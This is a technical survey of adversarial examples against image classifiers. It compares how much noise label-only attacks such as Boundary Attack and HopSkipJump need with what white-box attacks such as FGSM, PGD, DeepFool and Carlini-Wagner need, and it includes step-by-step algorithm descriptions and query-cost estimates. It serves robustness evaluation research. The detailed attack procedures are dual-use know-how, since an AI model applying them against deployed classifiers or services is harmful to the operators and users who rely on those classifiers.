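# Perturbation size of label-only adversarial attacks compared with white-box attacks

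## Adversarial examples, attacker access and how noise is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a different answer, although a person would judge it the same as before. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. The list has 1,000 labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that is the usual difficult benchmark.

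*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known adversarial example. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a faint pattern was added, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look alike to a person. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's number scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Given the pattern alone, the network returned "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

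Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of small perturbations to the way their effects add up across input values. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the sum will raise it by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change to each value stays at ε, but the effect on the sum grows with n, which is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. The attacker therefore has to find the right direction, and how hard that is depends on what information the attacker can get from the model.

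### What the attacker can see

A neural classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access more broadly to include knowledge of the training data and hyperparameters. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test models against worst-case adversaries.

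A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the scores the model returns. The attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs, but this takes many queries. A label-only attacker sees only the winning label. Two neighbouring inputs nearly always get the same label, so comparing them gives no information unless they lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes.

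In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model that they can inspect, then submits it to the target in the hope that it works there too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which introduced the label-only Boundary Attack, treats transfer attacks as a separate class because the attacker needs information about the training data to build the substitute. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which introduced a label-only successor, counts them as a kind of decision-based attack. A separate class seems better for comparing noise, because transfer attacks use gradients, though from the substitute rather than the target. Hybrid attacks combine a substitute with queries to the target.

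In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot read. They add an intermediate level of access, where the model returns scores for the top few labels. The strongest attack they could build for that level still fell short of existing label-only attacks. Since an attacker can ignore the scores, this means that researchers had put far more work into the label-only setting. More access therefore doesn't guarantee that the published attacks are better.

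An attack's access level describes the information it uses, which may be less than the target provides. For example, Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai. The service returned confidence scores, but they withheld these from the attack so that the result would count as label-only.

### One problem, three amounts of information

Write x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Chen and colleagues define a margin S(x′), which is positive exactly when the model's decision on x′ is the one the attacker wants. All the attacks that look for the smallest change then share one problem:

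minimise d(x′, x) subject to S(x′) > 0

where d is some measure of distance. The decision boundary is the set where S(x′) = 0. A white-box attacker can compute S and its gradient, a score-based attacker can compute S, and a label-only attacker learns only whether S is positive.

The definition of S depends on the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, and S is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the original label. In a targeted attack, the attacker must produce one chosen label, and S is the score of that label minus the highest score among the rest. A targeted attack can never need less noise than the best untargeted one, because the chosen label is itself a wrong label. On an ImageNet classifier with 20,000 queries per image, Chen and colleagues report a median l2 distance (defined below) of 0.84 for their untargeted attack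 and 10.95 for the targeted version.

The choice of target label also matters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), whose white-box attack became a standard benchmark, distinguishes between a random target, the easiest wrong label and the hardest wrong label. Brendel and colleagues drew targets at random on ImageNet but used the next label in the list on the two smaller datasets. Two figures for targeted attacks may therefore come from tasks of different difficulty.

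The smallest distance that solves the problem depends only on the classifier and the image, not on the attacker. Any x′ that an attack finds gives an upper bound on that minimum, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. So if a label-only attack returns more noise than a white-box attack on the same model and image, it has stopped further from the same minimum. The white-box attack may not have reached the minimum either, and the formula does not guarantee that it gets closer than the label-only attack.

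Many papers instead fix a noise limit ε in advance and test only whether an attack can change the label within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its result covers every ε at once, as accurately as its search allows. An attack with a fixed limit is not designed to reduce the noise below that limit, so its noise figures should not be used to compare minimum sizes.

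### Measuring the noise

Let N be the number of values in the input, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1. Colour images have three values per pixel. Four measures recur in the literature:

- l0 distance: the number of pixels that differ at all.
- l2 distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²).
- l-infinity distance: the largest single change, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
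- Mean squared error: the sum of the squared changes divided by N, which equals (l2)²/N.

Carlini and Wagner point out that, on this scale, switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off gives l2 and l-infinity distances of 1. On the 8-bit scale, both distances would be 255.

An l2 distance means little until one knows N. Dividing it by √N gives the root-mean-square change per value, and multiplying that by 255 expresses it in the brightness levels of an ordinary image file. For an ImageNet input √N is about 388. An l2 distance of 9.75, the median that Chen and colleagues report for their untargeted attack after 1,000 queries, is then a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels out of 255. The 0.84 that they reach after 20,000 queries is about 0.55 levels. (They use the same conversion but round up, and they write "bits" where they mean levels.)

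The same l2 distance is much coarser noise in a small image. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, show how much:

| Dataset | Values per image (N) | Root-mean-square change at l2 = 1, in levels of 255 | Mean squared error at l2 = 1 | l2 distance if every value moves by one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (28 × 28) | 784 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.11 |
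| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 × 3) | 3,072 | 4.6 | 0.00033 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 × 3) | 150,528 | 0.66 | 0.0000066 | 1.52 |

Mean squared error removes the dependence on N but squares the ratio between attacks. A drop in l2 distance from 9.75 to 0.84 is a factor of about 12, but the same drop is a factor of about 135 in mean squared error. Brendel and colleagues score attacks by mean squared error and Chen and colleagues by l2 distance, so comparing their ratios requires first taking the square root of the mean squared error ratios.

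An l2 distance cannot be converted exactly to an l-infinity distance, but it is always at least the l-infinity distance and at most √N times it. These bounds are very loose for ImageNet. An l2 distance of 0.84 could be a change of about half a level in every value or a change of 214 levels in a single value. An attack tuned for one measure may look poor under the other, so a fair comparison requires both attacks to have minimised the same measure.

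Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person, and they decline to judge which metric is best.

### Query budgets and averages

The noise reported for a label-only attack depends on the number of queries used, because the attack starts with a large change and gradually reduces it. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries per image, and on ImageNet their attack had still not converged. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack much longer, using an average of about 1.2 million model calls per image across 20 images for one ImageNet network. Attackers outside the laboratory may be limited to far fewer queries, and Suya and colleagues list rate limits, cost and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons.

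Studies must also choose how to summarise results for many images in one number. Some images are close to a decision boundary and others are far from it, so their distances can span several orders of magnitude. On the Clarifai models, Brendel and colleagues found errors around 10⁻⁷ for a few images and between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for most. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a range from under a tenth of a level to about 25 levels.

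Suppose an attack reaches a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷ on nine images and 10⁻² on a tenth. The median is 10⁻⁷ and the mean is about 10⁻³, ten thousand times larger. The tenth image accounts for almost all of the mean. The median describes the typical image and would not change if the tenth error were a hundred times larger.

Another advantage of the median is that a median squared error can be converted to a median l2 distance, because taking a square root does not change the order of the images. The conversion is exact if the number of images is odd. Means cannot be converted this way. In the example, the average of the ten images' root-mean-square changes is 2.6 levels, while the square root of their average squared error is 8.1. If a paper reports only the average of one measure, readers cannot calculate the average of the other from it.

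Published comparisons with white-box attacks mix medians and averages. Chen and colleagues compare their medians on CIFAR-10 with an average l2 distance of 0.33 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. If a long tail of difficult images raises the average above the median, this would make the white-box attack look worse than it is. The choice of images can instead lower the figures. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack free to choose the easiest wrong label needs no change on the other 20%, and these zeros lower the average or median. Chen and colleagues avoided this by testing only on images that the model had classified correctly.

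### What counts as success

Papers on these attacks use "success" in three senses, and a result can satisfy one and fail another.

The weakest definition of an adversarial example requires only that the model's label change to one the attacker wanted, whatever the size of the perturbation. Brendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "adversarial" in this sense, and that the model's decision on such an input "might make perfect sense to humans". This definition is nearly meaningless as a score for a label-only minimum-norm attack. The untargeted Boundary Attack, for example, meets it before taking its first step, because it starts from random noise that the model already labels differently from the original.

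A stricter definition of success requires the label to change while the noise stays within a threshold. Chen and colleagues use this definition when they plot success rates. The accuracy that remains under attack is then the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, so an attack with a 70% success rate reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 27%. These figures are meaningless without the noise threshold and query budget. NIST, for instance, writes that recent label-only and score-based techniques evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, but gives no noise size in that sentence.

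In the third sense, the classifier's label changes but a person still reads x′ as they read x. This sense matches the definition of an adversarial example and matters to anybody who relies on the classifier. Experiments usually assume that the content is intact. Suya and colleagues state that the evaluations they surveyed take the true label to be the same before and after the noise. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, formally require x′ to belong to the set of images that people perceive as clean, and a bound on the noise is one way to keep it there.

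An image can keep its content even when the noise is visible. Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, quasi-imperceptible, for perturbations that slightly impair the picture, and several of the Clarifai images had noise of that kind. The amount of noise an image can take before losing its content also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues changed MNIST digits by 0.25 per pixel value, or 64 levels out of 255, and observed that people could still read them easily, because each pixel in those images is in effect either ink or no ink. The same change would degrade a photograph more.

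The difference between changing the label and keeping the content intact is greatest in targeted attacks, which start from a real picture of the target class. In one run shown by Brendel and colleagues, the attack starts from a picture of a Dalmatian and aims to produce a photograph of a tiger cat that the model still labels as a Dalmatian. The label is correct at the start. After about 10,000 calls to the model, a person sees a cat and no trace of the dog, so the label is wrong. The picture became an adversarial example somewhere in between, but we can't tell when from the label, because it was "Dalmatian" throughout.

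## How white-box attacks find small perturbations

### The linear case

Consider a classifier with two labels that computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks the label from the sign of f(x). The vector w holds one weight per input value, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r changes f by w·r. For a given l2 size, that change is largest when r lies along w, so the shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector and has length

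|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w. The perturbation itself is r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, r is (−0.12, −0.16), an l2 distance of 0.2. An attacker who changed only the first value would have to move it by 0.33.

Under l-infinity distance, the best perturbation instead moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shortest distance is then |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1/7, or about 0.14, in the example. Under either distance, a white-box attacker needs only one gradient, because the gradient of f is w everywhere.

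Now suppose the attacker knows nothing about w, picks a random direction and moves along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. If the direction makes an angle θ with w, this takes 1/|cos θ| times the minimum l2 distance. A random unit vector in d dimensions has d components whose squares sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so |cos θ| is typically around 1/√d. The attacker therefore needs to move roughly √d times the minimum distance, which is 28 times for MNIST, 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet inputs. The median multiple is closer to 1.5√d, and one direction in ten needs about 8√d or more.

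Noise √d times as large as the minimum perturbation has a root-mean-square change per value equal to the minimum l2 distance. If the nearest boundary point is at an l2 distance of 0.2, random noise has to change a typical value by 0.2, which is 51 levels out of 255 and plainly visible.

### Random and adversarial noise in deep networks

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the factor of √d need not hold for them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that it does hold, up to constants and with high probability, if the boundary is flat enough. They also covered an attacker who searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. That perturbation is about √(d/m) times the size of the smallest one in the full space. Setting m = d gives the white-box case, and m = 1 gives a single random direction.

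The formula was tested on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces of d/100 dimensions, it predicts perturbations 10 times the minimum size, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11 times. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, still finds fairly small perturbations.

The evidence is weaker for a single random direction (m = 1). Fawzi and colleagues took measurements only down to m = d/100, and for m = 1 the paper includes only a picture of one image. The proof also requires a flatter boundary as m shrinks. At m = 1, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the image's distance from it, or about 750,000 times for ImageNet. From a plotted slice of one network's boundary, they estimated that the condition held for m = d/1000. So √d is a reasonable order of magnitude for a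 deep network, but they did not measure it directly.

A label-only attack falls between these two extremes. It starts without knowing the right direction and uses queries to find a better one. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the 1/cos θ rule means that a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the best one requires ten times the minimum noise, a cosine of 0.5 requires twice the minimum, and a cosine of 0.9 requires 11% more than the minimum. A white-box attacker can compute the local direction at any point, so the remaining difficulty is that this direction changes along the way.

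### Attacks that fill a fixed noise budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used for the panda, treats the network as linear and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss that training minimises, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation with an l-infinity distance of at most ε would raise it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

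The gradient at x may not predict the loss well further from x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found that on some datasets FGSM failed to change the labels of some images even with a very large ε.

The basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient as it goes. It starts with a perturbation δ of zero and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
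2. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and keep the pixels of x + δ between 0 and 1.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, a 2025 neuroscience paper, uses an update of this form and notes that a single step with α = ε is FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, is nearly the same procedure. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and replaces the clipping with a projection that suits the chosen distance. For l2 distance, the attacker divides the gradient by its length before stepping. If δ is then longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε.

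Both methods are sensitive to the step size α. If α is too large, δ jumps back and forth past good solutions, and if it is too small, the attack runs out of steps before reaching one. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), Croce and Hein blamed the weaknesses of earlier evaluations mainly on fixed step sizes and a lack of variety among attacks. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

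FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD all try to raise the loss within the budget, and none is designed to use less of it. An FGSM step of eight levels on an ImageNet photograph has an l2 distance of about 12.2 (before any clipping), even if a hundredth of that would have been enough to change the classifier's output. Comparing this distance with the median of 0.84 that Chen and colleagues report for their label-only attack would be worthless as a measure of what access to gradients does, because the 14-fold difference depends on the budget chosen for FGSM.

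### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack minimizes the size of the perturbation, subject to the constraint that the label must change. Gradient descent cannot enforce this constraint directly, because the label is constant almost everywhere and then switches abruptly. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack handle the constraint in different ways.

DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly. For two labels, it computes f and its gradient at the current point xᵢ, pretends that f is linear, and steps to where the boundary would then be:

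xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

It repeats this until the label changes. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own boundary with the original label. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the difference between the two labels' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It steps towards the closest boundary and then recalculates all the distances. The attacker therefore doesn't choose the final label, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only.

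DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation in one step on a linear classifier, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when the decision boundary is curved. Each step after the first computes the shortest path from the current point rather than from the original image, so the combined perturbation may not be the smallest possible. DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, without searching for a closer point on the boundary.

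Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured noise as the perturbation's l2 length divided by the image's l2 length. FGSM's average noise was 3.5 to 5.2 times DeepFool's on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On two ImageNet networks, it was 13 times DeepFool's for CaffeNet and 25 times for GoogLeNet. These ratios overstate DeepFool's advantage, partly because the FGSM runs applied one ε to all images, the smallest that changed the label on 90% of them. Images whose labels were easy to change therefore received far more noise than they needed. FGSM also optimises l-infinity distance, while the comparison used l2. An older method that does search for small l2 perturbations added only 4% to 30% more noise than DeepFool on the four smaller networks, though it took far longer to run.

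The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the constraint with a penalty. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the l2 version as

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ)

where L is positive while the attack has failed and c > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. In the notation of the margin S, which is positive when the attacker has the wanted label, the usual choice is L = max(−S, 0). The penalty disappears once the attack succeeds, and after that only the distance term matters. Carlini and Wagner compute S from the network's raw scores rather than from its probabilities. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the ordinary training loss is nearly flat and its gradient can vanish.

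In the linear example, with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, the solution is δ = −(c/2)·w when c is below 0.08, which stops short of the boundary. When c is 0.08 or more, the solution is the nearest boundary point. In theory this holds however large c is, but in practice the penalty from a much larger c dominates each step and gradient descent overshoots. The attack is slow because nobody knows the right value of c for a real network in advance, so it runs a whole optimisation for each of several values and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

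Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the search for c by adjusting a noise limit as they run. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) shrinks the limit when the current point has a wrong label and expands it when the label is still correct. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) controls the length of the perturbation separately from its direction. Both attacks compute one gradient per step.

### Tuning, and making sizes comparable

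The number of steps, the step size, the loss and the starting point all affect how close each of these attacks gets to the true minimum. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested how much such choices matter by running 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and recorded the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, whereas some implementations return only the last one.

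To include fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They doubled ε after a failure or halved it after a success until they had one working and one failing value, then repeatedly tried the midpoint. This turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack, but it divides the 2,000 passes among about ten runs.

The benchmark compares each attack with the best perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. Let ε₀ be the best known distance for the hardest image, and count any distance above ε₀ as ε₀. Averaging over the images that the network originally classified correctly, the score works out as

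optimality = (ε₀ − average distance of this attack) / (ε₀ − average best known distance)

The l2 scores on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Best implementation | Worst implementation |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 93.3 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 66.2 |
| BIM, with search over ε | 97.4 | 34.2 |
| PGD, with search over ε | 96.1 | 51.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 65.3 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 47.9 |
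| FGSM (l2 version), with search over ε | 45.5 | 44.3 |

A well-implemented Carlini-Wagner attack came close to the best known result, even though Cinà and colleagues gave it far fewer than the usual 10,000 steps. DeepFool was much further away and did worse than good versions of BIM and PGD, which aren't designed to find the smallest perturbation. A study that uses DeepFool as its white-box reference will therefore tend to make a label-only attack look closer to the minimum than it is.

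The score leaves out how the distances vary between images, so DeepFool's 67.2 does not mean that it used about 1.5 times the minimum noise. If the average best known distance were 30% of ε₀, the scores would correspond to about 1.1 times the best known noise for Carlini-Wagner, 1.8 times for DeepFool and 2.3 times for FGSM. If it were 10%, the ratios would be about 1.4, 4 and 6. These ratios underestimate the noise wherever an attack exceeded ε₀.

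Results can vary more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet under l2 distance, APGD scored 95.9 in one library and 36.2 in the original code. Cinà and colleagues found that the library version used a loss based on differences between the model's class scores, while the original used the ordinary training loss. They also found that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Tuning does not always make a white-box attack effective, because some defended models have misleading gradients (gradient masking).

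### How close the best attacks come

No single attack in AttackBench found the smallest known perturbation on every image, so combining attacks gives a tighter bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds such combinations from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, adding random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. It chooses the combinations on 17 defended models and tests them on 13 others. As in AttackBench, a score of 100% means matching, on every image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool.

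Under l2 distance, AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and 99.99% on the 13 test models. The largest combination, with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, scored between 98.4% and 99.95%. A combination with 4,000 passes equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the models. The combinations' advantage was smaller under l-infinity distance, where the largest one equalled or beat AutoAttack on 10 models.

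The comparison somewhat favours the combinations, because Scionis and colleagues drew them from the same pool that defines 100%. AutoAttack only tests whether it can succeed at a given ε, so they ran it at ten noise limits per model and interpolated linearly between the results. The 100% mark is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a better attack could lower that bound. All 30 models were defended, so the scores cannot be carried over to the undefended classifiers on which the noise of most label-only attacks was first reported.

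## How Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump work from labels alone

A white-box attack usually starts at the original image and moves outwards until the label changes. This doesn't work with labels alone, because small changes to the original image almost never change its label. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) calls Boundary Attack the first prominent label-only attack. Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however different it is from the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump starts in the same way but gets more information from each label.

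Both attacks can be illustrated with an input that has only two values. Suppose the original is (0, 0) and the label is wrong wherever the second value exceeds 1. The decision boundary is a horizontal line, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it has an l2 length of 1. An attacker who has reached the boundary at (3, 1) has a perturbation of length 3.16 and must use labels alone to find a direction that shortens it.

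### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as a random walk along the boundary. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a length of δ times the current distance from the original.
2. Add it to the current image, then project the result onto the sphere around the original, so that the distance is the same as before. Submit this image. If it has the original label, discard it and draw again.
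3. Move the image towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance, and submit it again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the image from before the step.

In the example, a sideways step from (3, 1) might lead to (2.9, 1.26), which is equally far from the original but lies above the boundary. The attacker can then shorten the perturbation by up to 21%, to (2.3, 1) and a length of 2.51, before the label changes back. A step in the other direction, to (3.09, 0.67), restores the original label, so the attacker discards it.

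The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If δ is small enough that the boundary looks flat at that scale, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. Brendel and colleagues therefore reduce δ when far fewer than half succeed and increase it when close to half or more do. They adjust ε in the same way, based on how often the move towards the original succeeds. The attack has converged when ε has shrunk to zero, because no move towards the original then keeps the label wrong.

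The attacker needs only a yes-or-no test and one image that passes it, so the procedure works regardless of how the model reaches its decision. The test could also be whether the original label has dropped out of the model's top five.

### Why rejected steps waste queries

With many dimensions, the sideways steps have to be very short. Let θ be the angle between the current perturbation and the shortest path to a flat boundary, so that the noise is 1/cos θ times the minimum. A sideways step has two effects. The sphere curves back towards the original's side of the boundary, so every step loses a little ground, in proportion to δ². The random direction also gains or loses ground, typically in proportion to δ/√d, where d is the number of input values. A step from the boundary keeps the wrong label only if the random gain exceeds the loss, and the chance of this is about the chance that a standard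 normal variable exceeds

δ√d / (2 tan θ)

For an ImageNet input at twice the minimum noise, θ is 60 degrees. A sideways step of 0.1% of the distance succeeds 46% of the time, a step of 0.9% succeeds 16% of the time, and a step of 2% almost never succeeds. At 1% above the minimum, even the 0.1% step succeeds only 9% of the time, so δ has to shrink further as the attack approaches the minimum.

Because the steps are short, with δ near tan θ/√d, each successful sideways step lets the attack cut the noise by only a fraction on the order of tan²θ/d. When the noise is twice the minimum size, this fraction is about 1 in 50,000 for ImageNet, so it takes tens of thousands of successful steps to reduce the noise noticeably. This is consistent with the 1.2 million model calls per image that Brendel and colleagues counted on one ImageNet network. On the same network, DeepFool needed about 7 forward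 and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 16,000 of each.

Boundary Attack doesn't use the information from failed steps. If a short sideways step restores the original label, the opposite step would probably have kept the wrong one, but the attack still draws its next direction from the same distribution as before. The rule for δ makes around half of the sideways steps fail. Chen and colleagues identify these rejections as one source of the attack's inefficiency, and they designed HopSkipJump to use the labels from both outcomes.

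### One iteration of HopSkipJump

Let x be the original image, and let φ(z) be +1 if the label of an image z is one the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. HopSkipJump starts with an image for which φ is +1. Each iteration finds the boundary, estimates the direction in which the margin S rises fastest there, steps in that direction, and returns to the boundary at a point usually closer to x.

To find the boundary, the attacker draws a straight line from the current image to the original and submits the midpoint. If the label at the midpoint is still wrong, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original; otherwise, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the interval, and the search stops when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the length of the line. This takes 15 queries for MNIST, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. The search returns the end of the interval that has the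 wrong label, so the attacker always holds a working adversarial example.

A single false answer can ruin the binary search, because the attacker then searches a half that the boundary doesn't cross. When Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) flipped 5% of an MNIST classifier's labels at random in *PopSkipJump*, HopSkipJump's median perturbation more than tripled. With 15 queries per search, a 5% error rate produces at least one false answer in 54% of searches. False labels affect the gradient estimate much less. According to the paper's formula, it needs only about 23% more queries at that error rate to stay as accurate.

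At the boundary point x_t, the attacker draws B random directions u_1 to u_B of length 1, submits x_t + δu_b for each, and computes

(1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

HopSkipJump keeps the directions that lead to a wrong label and reverses those that lead back to the original label, which Boundary Attack would discard. Every direction then points at least slightly towards the wrong side of the boundary. When the directions are added together, the components pointing that way add up, while the components along the boundary mostly cancel out.

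Here, unlike in Boundary Attack, the length δ is the distance from the original divided by d. It has to match the precision of the binary search, because if x_t is too far inside the wrong-label region, all B sampled images have the same label and the attacker learns nothing. With Chen and colleagues' settings, x_t is at most about one standard deviation of the samples from a flat boundary, so at least 16% of the samples still cross it.

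Such an imbalance makes the estimate noisier, and Chen and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the average label:

(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

where φ̄ is the mean of the B values of φ. Suppose 84 of 100 samples return a wrong label and 16 return the original one. The mean is then 0.68, so the 84 common results get a weight of 0.32 each and the 16 rare ones a weight of −1.68. The rare results deserve more weight because they narrow down the direction of the boundary more. On a flat boundary with many dimensions, the cosine between the plain estimate and the true gradient would be 61% of what it is exactly at the boundary. The correction raises this to 83%.

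At a distance of 10 from an ImageNet original, a sampled change of size δ alters each pixel value by about 0.00000017, far less than the 0.0039 between adjacent levels in an 8-bit image file. Experiments can use such small changes because they feed unrounded numbers to the network. Chen and colleagues tried five sizes on CIFAR-10, from a hundredth of their setting to a hundred times it, and their setting gave the most accurate gradients on average. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased δ by several orders of magnitude on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little effect on the final noise. They also made the binary search proportionally less precise, which suggests that the ratio of δ to the search's precision matters more than δ itself.

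After estimating the gradient, the attacker takes a step along it. In iteration t, the initial step length is the distance between the current image x_t and the original, divided by √t. If the model labels the resulting image correctly, the attacker halves the step and tries again until the label is wrong. Since x_t itself has a wrong label, a short enough step in any direction normally works.

This step usually increases the noise, but the binary search that follows reduces it. In the two-value example, the gradient points straight up, and the step from (3, 1) leads to (3, 4.16). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), so the noise falls from 3.16 to 1.23. A second iteration reduces it to 1.07. On a flat boundary with an exact gradient, the first iteration always halves the angle θ.

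When the gradient estimate is inaccurate, most of the step goes sideways and adds noise that the return to the boundary doesn't remove, so an iteration can end further from the original than it began. Shrinking the steps over time limits this. Chen and colleagues compared several rules for the step length on CIFAR-10, and dividing the distance by √t gave the lowest noise for a given number of queries. Constant step lengths did worse, and searching over many step lengths in each iteration eventually converged at a similar rate but used extra queries at the start.

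HopSkipJump's version for l-infinity distance changes every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the estimated gradient. To return to the boundary, it caps the change to each value at a common limit and lowers that limit. Its binary search is also finer and takes 35 queries on ImageNet. Boundary Attack has no l-infinity version, and it failed to reduce the l-infinity distance when Chen and colleagues used it against defended MNIST classifiers.

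### How accurate the estimated gradient is

The accuracy of the estimate is easy to calculate if the boundary is flat near x_t and x_t lies exactly on it. Let n be the unit vector along the true gradient. Each u_b has a component z_b along n and a remainder perpendicular to n. The label depends only on the sign of z_b, so φ·z_b is always |z_b|.

Along n, the B terms therefore all add up. For a random unit vector in d dimensions, the average of |z_b| is about √(2/(πd)), so the sum is about B·√(2/(πd)). At right angles to n, the terms are vectors of length close to 1 that point in random directions, and B such vectors add up to a length of about √B. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is the first length divided by the length of the whole sum:

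cosine ≈ B√(2/(πd)) / √(2B²/(πd) + B) = 1 / √(1 + πd/(2B))

The formula can be turned round to give the number of labels that a chosen cosine requires:

| Dataset | Cosine from 100 labels | Labels for a cosine of 0.5 | Labels for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 410 | 5,250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 1,610 | 20,600 |
| ImageNet | 0.02 | 78,800 | 1,010,000 |

A white-box attacker can compute the exact gradient with a single backward pass. On ImageNet, a label-only attacker needs about a million queries at one boundary point to estimate the gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true one, and the gradient will be different at the next point.

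Three published results support the formula. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the same expression, with d − 1 in place of d, for samples from a normal distribution. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) analyses HopSkipJump's estimate for perpendicular directions and puts the cosine at "only around 0.02" for 100 queries on ImageNet. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact average for Sign-OPT, a related label-only attack that also sums signed perpendicular directions. The result is close to √(2B/(πd)), which the formula also approaches when B is much smaller than d.

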